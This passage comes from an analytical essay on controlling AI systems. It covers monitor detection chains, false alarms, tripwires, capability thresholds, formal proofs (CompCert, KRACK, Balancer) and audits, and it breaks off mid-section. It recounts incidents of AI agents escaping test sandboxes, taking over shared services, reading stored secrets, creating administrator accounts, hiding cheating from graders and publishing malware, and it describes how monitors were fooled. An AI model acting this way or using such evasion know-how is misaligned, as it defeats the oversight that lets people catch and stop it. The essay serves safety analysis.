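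The shared service therefore seems to have mattered more than the lack of a proof, as Lampson's rule would suggest. The helicopter had a few narrow channels, and encryption prevented anyone from forging a command even if its unverified networking code failed. OpenAI's agents all had access to one large service, and their isolation depended on that service having no serious flaw. A proof of isolation is most useful when there are few channels out of the sandbox, and when somebody has verified whatever those channels connect to or made its failure harmless.

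The attackers also differed greatly in what they could do. DARPA's red team was a group of people attacking one aircraft, while OpenAI's agents worked in parallel, shared their discoveries and could keep trying after thousands of failures. If the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs hold, these advantages don't help an attacker. But the 2017 test against people can't rule out that a model able to find unknown flaws in ordinary software could also find a false assumption about the hardware, or a mistake in the informal argument that connects the partitions to the safety of the aircraft.

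The comparison has other weaknesses. It rests on one success and one failure that differed in almost every respect, so it can't show how much each difference contributed. Klein and colleagues were also describing technology they had helped to build, although DARPA's red team carried out the attacks. And the public record is probably unbalanced, because people have no reason to write an incident report when a sandbox holds, and a quiet leak may go unnoticed.

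A developer who can't verify a shared service can remove it, as OpenAI did, but the agent can then do less. If the service stays, the developer is relying partly on the agent not to look for flaws in it, so somebody still has to find out what the agent is disposed to do.

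## What can monitors and tripwires achieve, and what must be verified for them to work?

A monitor can detect a problem in an AI system but can't stop the system by itself. It contributes to control only if its alarm leads a person or another program to stop the system in time.

### The detection chain

For monitoring to stop a harmful action, a monitor has to be running where the action takes place, it has to recognise the action as harmful, and the response has to come before the harm does. The share of harmful actions that get stopped is therefore:

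coverage × detection × timely response

Detection here means the share of covered harmful actions that raise an alarm, and timely response means the share of those alarms that lead to a stop in time. If coverage is 0.8, detection 0.9 and timely response 0.7, monitoring stops about half of harmful actions (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504). A perfect detector would raise this only to 0.56, while improving timely response from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to about 0.65.

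Whether stopping half of harmful actions is good enough depends on the harm. Suppose an agent needs ten harmful actions to reach its goal, and catching any one of them ends the whole attempt. The chance that all ten get through is 0.496¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. Against a single action that nobody can undo, the same monitoring fails about half the time. The calculation for ten actions assumes that the chances of catching each one are independent. If no monitor is running on the part of the company's computers where the agent acts, all ten will get through.

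### A thousand false alarms

Harmful actions are rare, which makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The number of alarms is:

10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, checking them all takes one person just over four weeks of full-time work. Someone who has just dismissed a hundred alarms may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

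A second check on the alarms helps a great deal. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real ones and discards 99 per cent of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alarms remain. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first.

Anthropic says that in 2026 it searched about 481 million old transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, and Claude then reviewed those. It found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. People could not have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the finding that no other incidents were as severe depends on the judgement of a model that nobody has fully verified. Finding the four known cases is some evidence that the search worked, but it is a limited test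 because there were so few.

### Four signals at OpenAI

In the Hugging Face incident, both coverage and response failed. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. They covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking evaluations behind the incident, so it made no difference how good the monitors were.

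Staff and ordinary security tools noticed the agents anyway, several times. The table follows OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
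| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert led responders to a shared service that agents had taken over | OpenAI took the service offline that day and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

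Responders at OpenAI had worked out on 27 June that agents were using the shared service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the outage still didn't know this, although they needed the information to decide whether to restart the tests.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company's report for not including any employee's reasoning. The outside review, by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, doesn't explain the decision either. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). All four signals in the table fall outside those dates.

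The delay on 19 July also let agents gain more access. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, they read 956 stored secrets, took control of the machine underneath their container and created an administrator account. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitor is part of the trusted base of any safety claim that relies on it, so an agent that can obtain the monitor's credentials threatens the whole claim. Earlier delays had also left behind material that agents could use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that in a separate run the same day, another model used a key left over from earlier agents' activity to give itself administrator access.

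### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI says that if its "currently deployed" reasoning monitors had been running at the time, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, which left about three days to notice them. They also wrote freely about what they were doing. Some tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, and the technical report describes their reasoning about this as "highly explicit".

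Hindsight probably helped, though it's hard to tell how much. The monitors that OpenAI calls "currently deployed" are the ones it was using in late August, after it had revised and expanded its monitoring in response to the incident. When it reviewed old training and evaluation runs, it also used what it had learned to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't say whether the deployed monitors include those improvements.

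It also gives no false-alarm rate for the test. A monitor that flagged every run would also have paged the security team in time, but nobody would have had a reason to believe its alerts. Even a good alarm might have met the same response as the one on 27 June. The claim is decent evidence that the agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing, but it is little evidence of how often the monitors would catch an incident that nobody has studied yet.

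### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Monitoring depends heavily on access to a model's reasoning, as a METR researcher found after spending weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. That conclusion assumes that a model, like the researcher, has to plan in writing.

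The writing also has to be a reasonable guide to what the model is doing. One of Anthropic's four incidents shows that it can mislead even when the model conceals nothing. A configuration mistake gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise that was supposed to have none. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it could reach was a simulation.

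Anthropic later tested new reasoning-based monitors on the records of its incidents. They would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because the monitor, despite having access to all of the model's reasoning, accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated and concluded that nobody was being harmed.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that the stated belief did not drive the model's behaviour. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger signs that the environment was real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed the results of its actions, one at a time and without the preceding reasoning, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

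The last result suggests that it might help to add a second monitor that receives the actions and their results without the model's commentary. This monitor would lack the evidence that made OpenAI's agents easy to spot, so a developer would want both kinds. Some evidence supports using different monitors together. Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses on another model to detect hacking would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, including this one.

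Reading a model's reasoning therefore works as a control only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is about to do, and somebody has to establish that it does. Anthropic acknowledges that language models don't always write down everything that goes into their decisions. The gate on spending didn't depend on the model's written reasoning, because it checked only the payments.

### Gaps and delays at Anthropic

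Anthropic's monitoring coverage has also been incomplete. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, acknowledges that offline monitoring (examining records after the event) still misses some employees and some work on sensitive computer clusters. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights this admission and another, that Anthropic could not confirm part of its own account of an incident in which permission checks had failed, because there was no monitoring record to check.

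A larger gap involved outside contractors. Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These classifiers block answers as well as flag them, so the gap removed both a means of control and a source of knowledge. An earlier risk report, on the model Mythos Preview, had described errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic judged those errors tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones.

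Other developers probably have similar gaps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against the companies' defences. The companies could redact private information and withdraw without any announcement, so the published findings are more likely to understate the risk than overstate it.

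Full records are also of limited use if nobody looks at them for months. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed those tests only while collecting transcripts for METR.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. In response, it suspended live internet access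 for all its internal evaluations, a restriction that does not depend on monitoring.

### Stopping first and asking afterwards

Monitoring has sometimes led to quick action. OpenAI's alert on 27 June came within a day of the agents gaining administrator access to the shared service, although the response was poor. On 5 July the company took the service offline within hours of finding out what had happened to it. Neither prevented the break-in, and there are few public examples of an alarm stopping an agent before it did damage, perhaps because a successful block leaves a company with nothing to report.

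The surest way to shorten the delay is to block actions without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment, and for unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. For the actions it detects, this meets Schneider's condition that a mechanism must halt the program before the forbidden step. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its earlier incidents, though this too was a test on known cases.

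False alarms are more disruptive when blocking is automatic. At the rate in the example above, automatic blocking would interrupt harmless work about a thousand times for every nine harmful actions it stopped. A developer can rerun an interrupted test, but a customer whose agent stops halfway through moving a database has a much more serious problem.

OpenAI has chosen a compromise for its most severe alerts. Its monitors page researchers and security engineers at any hour, and OpenAI expects these responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas on 27 June the evaluation kept running because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. If responders had followed the rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

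Thirty minutes is still a long time for an agent. On 26 June, agents took 22 minutes to get from administrator access to two administrator accounts of their own. The delay can also be longer than 30 minutes, because the technical report sets a separate goal of notifying staff within half an hour of the first sign of trouble. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases. Until then, the rule depends on alerts being accurate enough that tired engineers don't habitually declare them false.

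### Tripwires

A rule like this is a tripwire, a condition fixed in advance that triggers a set response. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one way to control a very capable machine. His tripwires run diagnostic tests on the system, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if there are signs of danger. One example is a port that looks like an internet connection but leads to an off switch.

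Bait of this kind reduces false alarms, because harmless work seldom involves touching it. Suppose it catches only half of the 10 harmful actions in a million but raises one false alarm. Then five in six alarms are real, and it becomes reasonable to switch the system off at every alarm. OpenAI's plans for its research network include what it calls "deception-based tripwires". These will work only while the models can't tell bait from the real thing, and someone will have to keep testing that as models improve.

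Fixing the response in advance also helps because people who have to decide in the middle of an expensive training run have strong reasons to carry on. They may find it easier to follow a rule they accepted months earlier than to act on their judgement at the time.

AI companies have since applied the idea to models' abilities. Under a safety framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a company sets ability thresholds in advance and commits to certain measures if a model reaches them. A fake internet port detects contact automatically, but a model can cross an ability threshold without setting off any signal. Someone has to test for the ability, and if the result wrongly falls below the threshold, the company's commitments aren't triggered.

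### Thresholds that nobody can measure

Measuring the most capable models has become difficult. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes it half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the estimate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. With so few tasks, a model with an even chance on each would complete at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time, and could look far more reliable than it was. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities relevant to AI research as both growing fast and getting harder to measure.

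When tests are too easy, companies rely on weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged how far its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

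The disagreement seems to be about whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it accepted that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

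Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That estimate covers progress from all causes, and AI's help probably accounts for most but not all of the increase, so we can't use it to determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

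Outsiders are in an even worse position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is fair from a safety point of view, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement. Publication might not have settled the question, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

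When the evidence is this uncertain, the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. If the threshold is 2 and the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, a company that acts only once it is sure a model has crossed the threshold will wait until the low end of the range passes 2. A company that acts unless it is sure the model hasn't crossed should already have acted, because the high end is above 2. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows the second approach for severe alerts. The case for that approach is even stronger with an early warning threshold, because a company that waits for proof will get its warning late.

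## What does a formal proof secure when nobody can stop or change the system?

An early warning is useful only if somebody can still act on it. Some programs run where their makers can't reach them, and strangers may have copied others many times. Any assurance about such a program has to come from work done before its release. The strongest such assurance is a formal guarantee, or mathematical proof.

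### Two ways for a proved system to do harm

Russell and colleagues give the general form of the theorem:

If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

Even if the proof is valid, the system can do harm in two ways. If φ is false, the theorem doesn't apply and the system may violate ψ. If ψ is wrong, the system can meet it and still do something nobody wanted, like the robot vacuum cleaner that keeps dumping its dirt.

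The two can also combine. Suppose engineers prove that the door of a cold store stays locked all night, on the assumption that the store is empty. One night a worker is still inside. The door stays locked, as the specification requires, and the locked door harms the worker. The requirement would have been fine if the assumption had been true.

A night guard with a key would make this a minor incident. Without one, the outcome depends on whether the engineers got φ and ψ right. Some evidence of how often engineers do comes from software that one group proved correct and another group then tried to break.

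### Where bugs remain in proved software

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, comes with a computer-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes. The proof covers every program that CompCert compiles successfully and that avoids operations whose results C leaves undefined.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this and other compilers with randomly generated C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Since every program had only one correct result, any disagreement meant at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

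That included CompCert, but its errors were in places the proof didn't cover. One test program compared −1 with a value that is always 0 or 1. −1 is smaller, but CompCert's translation gave the opposite result. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that processes the source code first. Nobody had proved that part correct. Two more bugs came from a false φ. The formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions with numbers that were too large, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected.

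CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors, though they had found errors in the optimising stage of every other compiler they tested. Their test-program generator left out some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion, so the tests could have missed bugs in how CompCert handles those features. The result is still strong evidence that a proof removes the errors it covers.

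Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found much the same in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These are distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, here to keep copies of the same data consistent. The protocols for doing this are notoriously hard to get right. In more than eight months, they found no bugs in the proved protocols and 16 elsewhere.

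| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used one that can lose or duplicate messages |
| Specification and its tests | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require a repeated request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tools accept an incorrect program |

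Most of these faults were false assumptions, concentrated in a few hundred lines of code where proved and unproved parts met. The faults in the tools fit neither of Russell and colleagues' two categories, because a faulty checker may accept an invalid proof. Three prototypes are too few to establish how common each kind of fault is. The developers could change their software after learning of a bug, so a gap in the proof didn't have to be permanent.

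Often the proof covers only a design, and programmers then write the code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes this point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Antithesis is a software-testing company with an interest in saying so, but a proof about a design can't rule out mistakes made in coding it.

### Two true theorems about Wi-Fi

Two sound proofs can still leave a gap between what they cover. When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, the phone and the router exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key. A second protocol then uses that key to encrypt the traffic. Researchers had proved that the negotiated key stays secret, and others had proved the encryption protocol secure. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that, apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a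 decade.

Then Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced the KRACK attack. It let an attacker decrypt and forge Wi-Fi traffic, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017). Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* describes the result as a total loss of the privacy the protocol was meant to provide.

Both theorems were still true. The encryption is secure only if a device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. Reinstalling a key restarts the counter, and the proof about the handshake covered the key's secrecy but not how often a device installs it.

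Let the first theorem be "if φ₁, then ψ₁" and the second "if φ₂, then ψ₂". To rely on them together, engineers also need:

If ψ₁, then φ₂.

The WPA2 proof showed that the key is secret. Security also required that no counter value repeat. That doesn't follow from the key's secrecy, and no one had proved it. Makers could fix the flaw with a software update, but a router whose maker had stopped issuing updates would keep it.

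### What Balancer's auditors had proved

Programs on a blockchain can be harder to repair than a router. A blockchain is a ledger kept jointly by many computers, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it and can hold money. Balancer is an exchange built from smart contracts. Customers put digital tokens into shared pools and receive shares of those pools in return, and traders use the pools to swap one token for another.

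On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer v2 pools across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Estimates of the loss vary, and Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cites one of about $128 million from the security firm Cyvers.

The flaw was in how the contracts rounded numbers. In an example from Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, a pool had to convert 17 units of a token at a rate of about 1.058. The result is 17.99, but the code rounded it down to 17, an error of over 5 per cent. With 17 million units, the same step loses less than one unit. The developers had written in the code that they expected the effect to be minimal, which was true for a well-stocked pool, but the attackers found a way to make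 it significant.

In 2022, the verification company Certora formally proved that customers' shares in these pools never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool (Certora, *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack*, 2025). A small example shows why this wasn't enough. Suppose a pool holds £1,000 and has 100 shares, worth £10 each. Because of rounding, a trader who swaps one token for another and back comes out £1 ahead. After 100 round trips, the pool holds £900 and each share is worth £9. There are still 100 shares, and nobody has created a new one, so both proved properties hold throughout.

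Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw:

- Swapping a token for another and back never returns more than the trader started with.
- No operation by a user reduces the value of a share.

The first round trip in the example breaks both, since the trader gains £1 and the share value falls from £10 to £9.99. So ψ was too weak. The model behind the proof also had a weakness. Certora had replaced the pool's detailed arithmetic with a simpler description to make the proofs manageable, which it acknowledges can hide small rounding errors.

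Human auditors missed the flaw for other reasons. OpenZeppelin reviewed earlier pools in 2021. According to a comment in those pools' code, there was no rounding error unless later code replaced a certain function, and OpenZeppelin's conclusion depended on that function staying in place. From July 2021, Balancer's developers added new kinds of pool that replaced it, and OpenZeppelin's audits didn't cover them.

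Trail of Bits came closer in October 2021, when it reported the rounding behaviour in a related kind of pool, but it marked the finding "undetermined severity" because it couldn't establish whether anyone could exploit it. In September 2022 it reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the library containing the relevant mathematics was outside the agreed scope. Four firms had reviewed Balancer v2, each with a different scope, and a long list of reviewers can easily make coverage look better than it is.

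### Pools with and without a pause

People could still pause some of the pools but not other, similar ones, which allows a rare comparison. Rekt's *Balancer*, an article on a crypto news site, puts the first automated alert at 07:46 UTC. Within about 20 minutes, emergency controls run by the monitoring company Hypernative had triggered, and a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. Balancer could no longer pause the older version 5 pools, because their contracts allowed a pause only for a limited time after launch.

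The crypto news outlet ForkLog reports that the version 5 pools suffered most of the damage, while the version 6 pools avoided extensive losses. In a statement quoted in FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after 120 million Balancer hack* (2025), Balancer likewise explained that many of the pools were "outside the pause window". The security firm BlockSec adds that the lack of a pause allowed copycat attacks. According to Rekt, the first came 53 minutes after the original attack began.

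The two groups of pools differed in age and may have differed in how much money they held, so comparing their losses doesn't isolate the effect of the freeze. Nobody knows what the version 6 pools would have lost without it. But Certora identified the cause at 10:30 UTC, more than two hours after the freeze, so protecting the version 6 pools didn't require knowing what the flaw was.

Letting a power like this expire protects customers from the contract's operators, because whoever can freeze a pool can freeze the customers' money. Many people use such exchanges precisely because no company has that power over them. But when nobody can stop the contract, customers have to depend on its code.

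A cap on withdrawals would avoid part of this dilemma, because nobody would have to trigger it. Trail of Bits recommends such limits, along with delays and the power to pause, because they reduce the damage even from unforeseen attacks. With a cap of 1 per cent of a pool's assets in any hour, the attackers could have taken at most about 3 per cent by the time Certora found the cause, 2¾ hours after the attack began. The cap would also delay honest customers who wanted to withdraw large sums.

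People outside Balancer had some control too. About two hours into the attack, the operators of the computers that run Berachain, a blockchain with an exchange built on Balancer's code, jointly halted the whole blockchain. Rekt reports that $12.86 million was recovered there. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, lists about $8 million in other rescued funds, including $4.1 million that Balancer and Certora moved out of vulnerable pools before attackers got to them. StakeWise, a company whose tokens were in some of the pools, separately recovered about $19.7 million.

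These rescues returned only part of the money. In March 2026 Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced it was winding down, although the exchange would continue (The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026)).

### Proofs about neural networks

With a compiler or a smart contract, engineers at least know what each line of code means and what machine will run it. Russell and colleagues point out that AI systems, especially robots, work in environments that their designers only partly know. One option is to prove a property that doesn't involve the environment, such as a relation between a network's inputs and outputs.

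A quicker method than Katz and colleagues' case-splitting carries a range of values through the network. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. It has two nodes and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b)

y = h₂ − h₁

Since 2a − b lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so does h₁. In the same way, h₂ lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The output y is therefore at least 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5 and at most 2.2 − 0.7 = 1.5. If y must be positive, these few sums prove that it is for infinitely many inputs.

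The method is fast because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. It allows h₂ to be at its lowest while h₁ is at its highest, which can't happen because both depend on the same a and b. Here y simplifies to 2b − a, which lies between 0.7 and 1.3. If the requirement were that y exceeds 0.6, the method would return "don't know" even though the network satisfies it. In a deep network, the gap between the computed range and the true range can grow with every layer.

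Tools such as α,β-CROWN combine sharper ranges with case-splitting, and engineers have used them on image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually prove robustness around one picture, meaning that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This guarantees protection against a certain kind of tampering. If the picture shows a road sign, however, the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign from another angle, because the pixels differ by far more than that amount. People want a proof that the classifier recognises road signs, but nobody has a formula for that property. For a chatbot, it is hard even to define a small change, because adding the word "not" barely alters the text of a sentence but completely changes its meaning.

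Another kind of theorem concerns the learning process. Suppose a training method selects one model from a finite set H, and the model makes no mistakes on m random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is below ε if:

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has up to 2^16,000,000 possible settings. This formula requires about 1.1 billion examples to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network's error rate is below 1 per cent. Russell and colleagues note that such bounds can require prohibitively large samples. Testing a finished model on fresh data requires far fewer examples, but both approaches assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, and an attacker has good reason to supply inputs that don't.

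### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to include the environment in the proof. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

This is the opening theorem with the world model as φ and the specification as ψ. For an AI system that manages an electricity grid, the world model would describe power lines, generators and demand, including how uncertain demand is. The specification might require the voltage to stay within set limits. In 2024 ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its director.

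The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Let p be the chance of harm that the verifier has proved for a world that fits the model, and let q be the chance that the real world doesn't fit it. Then:

chance of harm ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, people can be sure only that the chance of harm is no more than about one in a hundred. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change that limit.

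Defenders of the approach reply that engineers can use a world model that allows for every plausible value, just as brake designers plan for a slippery road. This lowers q but sometimes makes the system needlessly cautious. Defenders also say engineers can keep to tasks with well-understood physics, such as running the grid, or compare the model's predictions with events while the system runs and switch to a backup when they don't match.

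The last reply is probably the best one, but it depends on control because it assumes somebody will notice the risk q and respond to it. When nobody can stop the system, the only safeguards left are caution and a narrow choice of task.

A separate objection concerns the specification. Voltage limits are easy to write down, but "does not harm people" would need a world model that includes people and predicts, among other things, how they react to advice. So the proposal is still a long way from a usable proof for general-purpose assistants, though it is much more promising for systems that control physical equipment.

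### Do cheaper proofs help with the specification?

AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs millions of lines long, so proving things is quickly getting easier. Easier proofs would have helped with one of the two problems at Balancer. Certora simplified the arithmetic because the full version was too hard to handle. When it later worked on the exchange's third version, some calculations were still too complex for an end-to-end proof, so it added tests instead. If proofs took little enough effort, engineers could keep the real arithmetic.

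The other problem was that nobody had specified the right property, and a prover checks only the properties it is given. Reducing the work each proof takes helps here too, though less directly. Engineers who have time for two proofs choose the two properties that seem most important. If they have time for two thousand, they can try every property that anyone has wanted from an exchange, and each failed attempt may expose a bug or a badly worded requirement. Certora says that it routinely proves, for other clients, properties like the two that were missing here.

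A long list like that exists because people have built many exchanges and lost a lot of money on them. An AI agent that runs a company's purchasing has no such history. Another AI system could suggest properties, but a person would still have to judge whether an agent that met all of them would do what the company wanted. Russell and colleagues observe that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

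Attackers benefit from better tools as well. According to Trail of Bits, they have turned to subtle arithmetic errors as easier targets have become scarce. In 2021 few people in the industry saw rounding as a serious danger. A valid theorem doesn't weaken with time, but if nobody can change the system, the same unproved parts around the theorem will have to withstand attackers years later.

### Models that anyone can download

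Some AI developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download the models and run them on their own computers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could stop all use of its research model because it still held the weights. A developer that has published its weights can take down its own copy but can't delete anybody else's.

The verification claim about a system was that S meets R in every environment of a stated kind. After publication, other people choose the environment. They can connect the model to tools that the developer never tested, and they can leave out the filters and monitors that the developer would have run on its own servers. They can also train the model further, which makes it a new system, S′, that nobody has verified. For a guarantee to survive publication, it would have to take a much stronger form:

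E, S′ ⊨ R, for every S′ that people can make from S and every E in which they might run it

Nobody has a proof like this for a large language model. Nobody ever will if "can make from S" has no limit, because enough further training can turn the published network into almost any other network of the same shape.

An AI system that rewrites itself could try to prove each new version safe before adopting it. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Russell and colleagues point out that an AI system therefore can't straightforwardly gain assurance about a successor that reasons by rules as strong as its own.

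Balancer had a smaller version of the same problem. Other exchanges had copied its v2 code, and Rekt counts 27 copies with the same flaw. Balancer could not pause any of them, and copycat attacks were still happening a week later. But people who run computers or protect likely targets still have some control over what a published model can do. Berachain's operators had this kind of control over a contract that its authors could no longer stop.

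Publishing the weights also helps verification, because any researcher can study them without asking permission. A developer can get some of that benefit before giving up control by letting outside researchers examine the model while it runs only on the developer's servers, and publishing it later. It is hard to say how long to wait, since Balancer's flaw was in public code for more than four years before anyone exploited it.

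## Can an audit of a model's behaviour and internals replace control over it?

An audit is a search for hidden faults or aims in a finished model, for example by outside researchers before its release. If audits were reliable enough, a developer could release a model that had passed one and worry much less about being able to stop it later. Researchers have measured audits' reliability by hiding faults in models and asking other people to find them, and the results so far are mixed at best.

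### Behaviour and internals

In a behavioural audit, researchers put the model in many situations and look at what it does. They might give it a chance to cheat, ask it about its aims, or have another AI model hold long conversations with it in search of bad behaviour. This can reveal a fault only in situations that somebody tries. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 conversations. The chance that 1,000 test conversations reveal it is:

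1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

Once the model is in public use, the same fault will appear about 100 times in every million conversations.

An interpretability audit looks inside the model instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A common tool, the linear probe, takes a weighted sum of them:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

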